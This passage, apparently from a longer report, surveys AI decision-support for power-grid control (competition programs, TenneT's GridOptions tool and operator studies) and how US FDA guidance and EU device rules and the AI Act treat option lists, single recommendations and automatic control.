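A recent entry managed without RL. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, describe a program that completed 189 of 208 test weeks in the 2026 competition. It shortens the list in four stages:

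1. Before the competition, the researchers built a library of 907 settings for 40 substations, all of which had relieved overloads in simulation.
2. When a line is overloaded, the program considers only library settings for substations at the ends of congested lines and for the six substations with the most connections.
3. It adds up to three line disconnections, chosen by a quick estimate. If line *e* carries a flow *f_e* and a fraction *L* of it would shift to line *l*, the new flow on line *l* is

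$$f_l^{\text{new}} = f_l + L f_e$$

For example, disconnecting a line that carries 50 megawatts adds 20 to a neighbour that picks up 40% of the flow.

4. It simulates the remaining candidates over the next ten minutes and picks the one with the lowest cost, which depends mainly on overloads. It can combine switching in different regions with changes to generation.

The program uses two optimisation programs to calculate the generation changes instead of putting them into bins. The researchers removed its parts one at a time and ran each version on the same 764 simulated weeks to find out which parts mattered.

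| Version | Weeks completed |
|---|---|
| Full program | 706 |
| Without a second search through substation settings outside the library | 689 |
| Without the team's own generation optimiser | 682 |
| Without the older generation optimiser | 631 |
| The older generation optimiser alone | 70 |
| No action at all | 152 |

The older optimiser did worse on its own than taking no action, mostly because it led to generation changes that the power stations couldn't make. But removing it from the full program, where a simulation checks the optimiser's proposals before they take effect, reduced performance more than removing any other part tested. A shortlist of switching actions evidently works best alongside continuous adjustments.

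The researchers also tried learned components in earlier versions. A network that proposed extra actions gave no detectable benefit, and one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written formula. A policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. This is evidence only about one team's models, but it shows that a strong grid program doesn't need RL.

Part of the program's success comes from a rule in the competition. The simulated opponent can't attack a region if one of the target lines there is already out of service, so the program keeps one such line disconnected in each region to prevent attacks. This cut the number of attacks across the 764 weeks from 2,378 to 62, but it wouldn't stop a storm from damaging other lines in the region. As with drug doses, vetting the list of actions wouldn't reveal the problem, because disconnecting a line is a legitimate action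 and the problem is when the program does it (claim 2).

### Programs that have to ask for help

In most of these competitions, the programs acted alone, but a 2021 edition required them to warn a human operator when they were likely to fail. Marot, Donnot and colleagues designed that edition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), because they expected operators to remain in charge for the foreseeable future.

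A program could raise an alarm for one of three regions of the grid. Each alarm used up one unit of an "attention budget", which grew by 1.5 units a day and could never exceed three. A program could therefore raise at most about 13 alarms in a week of 2,016 decisions. If the grid then failed *m* minutes after an alarm, the alarm scored

$$100\left(1 - \frac{|35 - m|}{25}\right) \times F$$

where *F* is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for the wrong one. Only alarms between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure counted. Anything later would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and anything earlier would be too vague. An alarm 45 minutes ahead scored 60 in the right region and 40 in the wrong one. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200, and a week without a failure scored 100. Alarm scores made up 30% of the total.

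This is an alternative to offering options at every step. The program handles routine decisions, and the person attends to the few that the program predicts it will get wrong. But the competition used a formula in place of a human operator, so it tested whether programs could predict their own failures, not whether people could take over successfully. False alarms also only used up budget, whereas a real operator might start to ignore them.

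### GridOptions: a list for tomorrow's grid

According to NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the US have tools that search for better topologies, either partly developed or in operation. One of the best documented is GridOptions, which TenneT uses in the Netherlands. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes its first version, which covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. Operators use it in the evening, when they check whether any lines are forecast to be overloaded the next day.

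GridOptions doesn't use RL. It searches for daily schedules, which the designers call strategies, as follows:

1. A fast, approximate calculation finds the load on every line for each allowed topology and each period of the day. It repeats this with each important piece of equipment out of service in turn. To keep the number manageable, a topology can have at most three open couplers.
2. A filter favours topologies that stay within the limits for many periods in a row.
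3. An algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network combines these into strategies. Each strategy has a cost, which is a weighted sum of line loading, the number of switching actions and other drawbacks. The program repeats the search with many random sets of weights.
4. The program groups the strategies by the substations they change and keeps a few from each group, such as the one with the lowest loading and the one with the least switching. This usually leaves 20 to 30.
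5. The simulator that TenneT uses in its daily work recalculates the results more accurately.

The weights can change which plan is best. Suppose the usual topology has a loading penalty of 1 in the morning, 6 at midday and 1 in the evening, while an alternative has a penalty of 3 each time. If each switch adds 1, the best plan is to use the alternative at midday and then switch back, for a total of 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 7 instead of 8. If each switch adds 3, that plan totals 11, and it is better to keep the usual topology all day. By varying the weights, the tool can offer both plans and let the operator decide how much switching is worthwhile. This gives the operator a more meaningful choice than a list of nearly identical doses.

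The operator sees a table of the strategies and the highest line loading in each period. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. The table also shows how many substations each strategy changes and when. The operator can then look up individual lines and the exact switches to change.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often cut the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%. On one day, switching two substations in the morning relieved several hours of congestion. They don't give results for a large set of days, so it is unclear how often the tool finds an improvement this large.

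Producing new strategies every day proved impractical because the calculations took too long and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar strategy before they could safely use it. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which the team planned to update about once a month after reviewing new strategies with the operators. Each evening, the tool calculates how the shortlisted strategies would perform under the next day's forecast.

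This is stronger support for claim 2 than a list of permitted drug doses, because people vet the options beforehand and a trusted simulator then tests each one in the conditions in which they might use it. A fixed list may not include the best strategy for an unusual day, but it can still be valuable. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) reports that a small set of topologies chosen in advance for a simulated grid reduced generation costs when tested on a full year of data.

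### What happened when operators used it

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, senior operators at TenneT. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four finished without help, the other four needed some, and nobody failed a task. The average success score was 90 out of 100. The average score on a questionnaire about trust in AI and willingness to use it was 69.

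Three of the operators then used the tool freely while the researchers recorded them. They first looked at the usual topology, found the hours with overloads, and only then opened the list of alternatives. This order may protect against automation bias, because operators examine the problem before seeing any solutions. Operators sometimes skipped the drawings of the switches because they already knew which ones to change. This familiarity is a benefit of a stable list, but it could also make people check less carefully.

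The three operators rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at 0. These ratings are weak evidence, since the researchers had picked two of the three for doing so well on the earlier tasks. More importantly, the study never gave operators a poor recommendation, so it doesn't show whether they can spot one, and it didn't measure whether the tool improved their decisions. It does show that operators can understand and use a list of strategies.

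*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) argues that giving operators evidence for and against several options makes better use of their expertise than giving them a single recommendation to accept or reject. It also suggests that operators should be able to enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's. This would do more for operators' authority (claim 4) than a longer list of options, because they could test an idea that the designers had left out.

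### AI4REALNET and the missing tests of RL advice

The operator study received funding from AI4REALNET, an EU and Swiss project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. The project, which runs until March 2027, also develops RL systems to advise operators. Its official report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, describes RL programs for grids and railways, along with 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios. It includes plans to measure operators' trust and workload, but no results from operators. It reports that a program trained by imitation did better than the deep RL programs used for comparison.

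In February 2026, the project's coordinator presented a platform that combines RL programs, warnings of likely failure and suggestions that operators can adopt (Bessa, 2026, in *AINETUS*). The team planned to connect the parts on a computer at RTE that April. The platform is now open source (Enlit World, *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*). There seem to be no published results yet from control-room staff using its RL advice. The best evidence on grid advice therefore comes from GridOptions, which relies on search.

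### Which actions suit a list

Switching plans work well as a list of options when operators have time to compare them. Each plan can be specified exactly, a few distinct plans can cover most situations, and power flow is understood well enough to predict what each plan would do.

The right number of options depends on how much time operators have. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) held two sessions in TenneT's control room for *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, in which operators explained their reasoning aloud. For the day before, when forecasts are uncertain and operators have time to explore, the researchers propose separate sets of plans for different forecasts. Later, as the forecast becomes more certain, they propose one set of plans to adopt in stages. When a line has just failed, they propose that the operator name the region and the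 time limit, and that the tool return a single plan. Nobody has yet tested these designs in operation, but they fit the wider evidence that a list is useful only if people can compare the options.

Redispatch is poorly suited to a list of options because a program can calculate the required amount directly. Suppose a line is overloaded by 12 megawatts, and each megawatt of generation moved from one power station to another relieves it by 0.3, so the operator needs to move 40 megawatts. If the list offers only 25 or 50, the operator has to choose 50 and pay to move 10 megawatts more than necessary. A better design would list a few switching plans and show the exact redispatch that each would still require. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) follows the same order on two real European grids. It aims to find better topologies in under 15 minutes and leaves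 any remaining congestion to redispatch.

Boiler settings suit discrete options even less, because there are dozens of them and they interact. A designer could offer a few complete sets of values as named plans, such as one for high efficiency and one for low emissions, but each plan would still need an exact value for every setting.

Some choices are naturally discrete but too frequent for a person to make. Grid operators balance supply and demand from moment to moment by buying reserve power, known as control energy, from a list of priced offers. At Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, an AI tool now picks the cheapest suitable offers and activates them automatically, while staff keep an overview (Swissgrid, 2026).

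## How US and EU rules treat options, single recommendations and automatic control

Part of Claim 5 is that a system that offers a short list should be simpler to deploy. This can be true in US medicine, because software that shows a doctor several treatments may avoid regulation that applies to software that names only one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, counts only some advisory software as a device. A company may need the FDA's clearance or approval before it sells a device.

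### Four conditions in US law

Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The statute, as published by GovInfo, the US government's document service, excludes advisory software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from devices that test samples such as blood, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
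2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The references to lists, single recommendations and urgency come from the FDA's guidance, not from these conditions. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows companies how the agency interprets the law.

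The fourth condition is the hardest for RL to meet. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that companies identify the software's inputs, explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and point out anything missing from the patient's data. A doctor can check guideline-based advice by comparing the patient with the guideline, but can't check a Q-value that way, because it summarises thousands of records and assumes a particular series of later decisions. An RL system could show how many similar patients got each dose and what happened to them. The FDA includes machine learning among the methods a company might describe, so a learned policy can in principle qualify. But the agency also expects the inputs to include all material information, which would be a problem for a system like OVISS, which had no data on the timing of antibiotics.

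Two of the FDA's examples show that listing options isn't enough to keep a program from being classed as a device. Both programs rank treatments using a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression, and neither is for urgent decisions. The cancer program isn't a device, because it gives the doctor the full studies and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. A third program, which lists follow-up options after a mammogram, is closer to RL because it learned from 100,000 cases. It is a device because the doctor can't see which inputs it considered, which ones mattered most or whether the results are likely to apply to other patients.

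The condition concerns whether the software makes independent review possible, and doctors may not do that review. In the simulated sepsis ward, they did not look at the explanations significantly more when the advice was dangerous. The FDA notes that companies may need usability tests to show that independent review works. But an official said at a public briefing in March 2026 that the agency had no specific recommendations about what such tests should show, according to the FDA's transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

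### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) is, despite its title, a consultancy's transcript of the 2022 version.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, ranked or unranked | Meets condition 3 unless the decision is time-critical | Meets condition 3 |
| Single recommendation | Fails condition 3 | Fails condition 3, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
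| Time-critical decision | Fails conditions 3 and 4 | Fails condition 4 |

In 2022 the FDA preferred lists because of automation bias, arguing that people given a single answer rather than a list are more likely to accept it without considering other information. In its 2026 guidance the FDA still warns about automation bias but no longer makes this comparison. The sepsis experiment with 228 physicians gives little reason to restore it, since physicians shifted towards the plans on a list of good options about as strongly as they shifted towards a single recommendation.

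Critics had also objected that the 2022 guidance went beyond the statute. They included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent* reports that Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, attacked the test for time-critical decisions in particular. His objection is reasonable for condition 3, which covers recommendations and doesn't mention how quickly the doctor must act. But urgency is relevant to condition 4, because a doctor who has to act within a minute can't independently review much. The 2026 version fits the statute better because it considers urgency only under condition 4.

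This change makes little difference to software that offers a list of options, which has to meet all four conditions anyway. For single recommendations, it limits the new leniency, which excuses only a failure of condition 3. For example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can benefit from the leniency, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. At the March briefing, the FDA added that some 24-hour predictions could still meet condition 4, and that use in intensive care doesn't by itself make software a device.

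Companies can't be sure what two phrases in the FDA's guidance mean. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Technology* pointed out that the 2022 version never defined a "time-critical" decision, and the 2026 version doesn't set a number of minutes or hours either. It is also unclear when only one option is "clinically appropriate". One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors could often reasonably choose among several antibiotics, so the agency may be interpreting the phrase generously. Public comments might have exposed such problems, but the FDA didn't ask for any before issuing the revision. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes this substantial.

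### One sepsis adviser in three versions

Suppose a company builds a norepinephrine adviser with the five doses from the earlier example. The adviser reads the patient's blood pressure every hour and estimates a Q-value for each dose. The first version shows the doctor one dose, 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The second shows all five, ranked. The third sets the infusion pump automatically. The FDA's published examples make it fairly clear how it would likely treat each version.

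All three versions are probably devices under both the 2022 and the 2026 guidance. In one of the FDA's examples, software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings fails condition 1 because repeated measurements count as a pattern, and hourly blood pressure would presumably fail too. A patient in septic shock may also need a new dose within minutes, which leaves a doctor little time to check the advice. The company could argue that a doctor reviewing a stable patient every four hours has enough time, but the software would presumably still fail condition 1.

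The result changes if the company instead makes a product that recommends intravenous fluids once a day for patients who don't need urgent treatment. The FDA gives almost the same example, in which software that interprets daily blood tests and recommends several fluids isn't a device if the doctor can review the basis of the advice.

| Version | Norepinephrine, hourly readings | Daily fluids, 2022 guidance | Daily fluids, 2026 guidance |
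|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Device | Device | Device, but no enforcement if it is the only appropriate option |
| Ranked list of five | Device | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis |
| Automatic delivery | Device | Device | Device |

Offering options can therefore change a system's legal status, but only when its data, timing and explanation are already acceptable. The leniency for single recommendations would be hard to claim for most sepsis doses, because doctors disagree about those doses.

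Condition 3 depends on how many options the system shows, which has little to do with discretisation. A continuous system can meet it by offering three exact doses. The AI Clinician would fail it because it recommends only one of the 25 combinations it chooses from. Advice for patients also fails, however many options it includes, so an app like the McGill insulin system would be a device in the US.

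The rules could also give a company that wants to avoid regulation a reason to replace hourly readings with a daily test result, even if the hourly readings would improve the advice. In simulations by Frost and colleagues, insulin policies got worse when the records lost detail about timing. There is no evidence here that companies have degraded their software to avoid regulation.

### Why a legal category is not a safety rating

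The one-dose and five-dose versions can run the same algorithm. The system has only five doses to choose from, so the five-dose version lists all of them in order of Q-value, and the top one is the dose that the one-dose version would recommend. For a product like the daily fluids adviser, the company could move from one legal category to the other by redesigning the screen, without learning anything new about whether the advice helps patients.

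A worse algorithm can face lighter regulation than a better one. In the earlier example of inaccurate Q-values, the single recommendation was better than the list. A product with the same errors that met the other conditions would avoid device regulation if it showed the list, but might not if it showed the single recommendation.

Congress evidently recognized that excluded software could be harmful, because the statute lets the FDA bring a program back under device rules if it finds that using the program is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The FDA must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. It must also consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the advice. The agency can still regulate software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class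 of device.

Device status means that the company has to follow device rules, but it doesn't prove that the device is safe. The evidence the company must provide depends on the type of device and the risk.

### What the FDA asks of automatic systems

The third version of the norepinephrine adviser is what the FDA calls a physiologic closed-loop controlled device, because it measures something in the patient's body and automatically adjusts a treatment in response. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists systems that adjust fluids or blood-pressure drugs as examples, alongside automatic ventilators and insulin pumps. The definition applies whether the treatment changes smoothly or in fixed steps.

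Under the guidance, the manufacturer should analyse three sources of danger, the first of which is the patient. The manufacturer should work out how quickly blood pressure responds to the drug, how much the response varies between patients and over time, and what else could disturb blood pressure, such as another drug or a change of position. If doctors normally base the dose on a full examination and the device uses only blood pressure, the manufacturer should identify that difference.

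The second source is the equipment. A sensor may be inaccurate, a message may arrive late, or the pump may deliver a different amount from the one the program chose. If the target pressure is 65 and the sensor reads 10 too low, the controller will keep raising the dose until the display shows 65 and the real pressure is 75. The controller can't detect this error, though a doctor who examines the patient might. The guidance also describes a fallback mode, which the device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating.

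The third source is the user. The FDA warns that people who no longer make each decision may trust the device too much, lose track of the patient's condition, or forget how to manage the treatment themselves. Google's automated cooling raised similar worries.

The closed-loop guidance's recommendations include animal studies, computer simulations, tests with real hardware and tests of how people use the device, though not every recommendation applies to every product. Advisory software that isn't a device needs no submission to the FDA, so its maker doesn't have to show the agency any of this. An adviser that is a device comes under device rules, but it has no pump to control, and the doctor provides the fallback.

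The FDA says the guidance isn't intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and advises manufacturers to discuss their design and test plan with the agency instead. A company with an RL controller therefore knows which hazards to analyse, but not what evidence would show that a learned policy is safe.

### The European Union: device rules first

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the US exclusion for advice that a doctor can review. Software that provides information for treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III, the highest class. Under that wording, a norepinephrine adviser could be in class III whether it shows one dose or five. Closed-loop systems that largely determine a patient's treatment are also in class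 III, under a separate rule.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device rules require an independent assessment. All three versions of the adviser would therefore be high-risk, and Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee such systems. The provider has to design the system so that the people in charge of it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

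- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A single recommendation, such as IntelliLung's, can meet these requirements if the doctor is free to prescribe something else. A list of five options would be harder to defend if doctors had to choose from it, because they couldn't override the list. Article 14 also doesn't treat a list as a remedy for automation bias.

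The stop button is more complicated when the system delivers the drug automatically. Suddenly stopping norepinephrine can make a patient's blood pressure collapse, so the safe state would probably be to hold the current rate and call a nurse. The designer has to choose that state in advance, as Google's engineers did for their cooling plants.

The hospital also has a duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior doctor may have an override button but not feel able to use it, and screen design can't solve that problem.

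These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set their start date for these devices as 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A separate proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would not apply to them directly.

The dates are more pressing for electricity grids, where AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity is also high-risk. The duties for those systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the November 2025 proposal would postpone them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A grid operator therefore needs to check the Act's current consolidated text to see whether they already apply. A tool that operators rely on to prevent overloads could count as a safety component, while one that only suggests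 cheaper switching plans might not.
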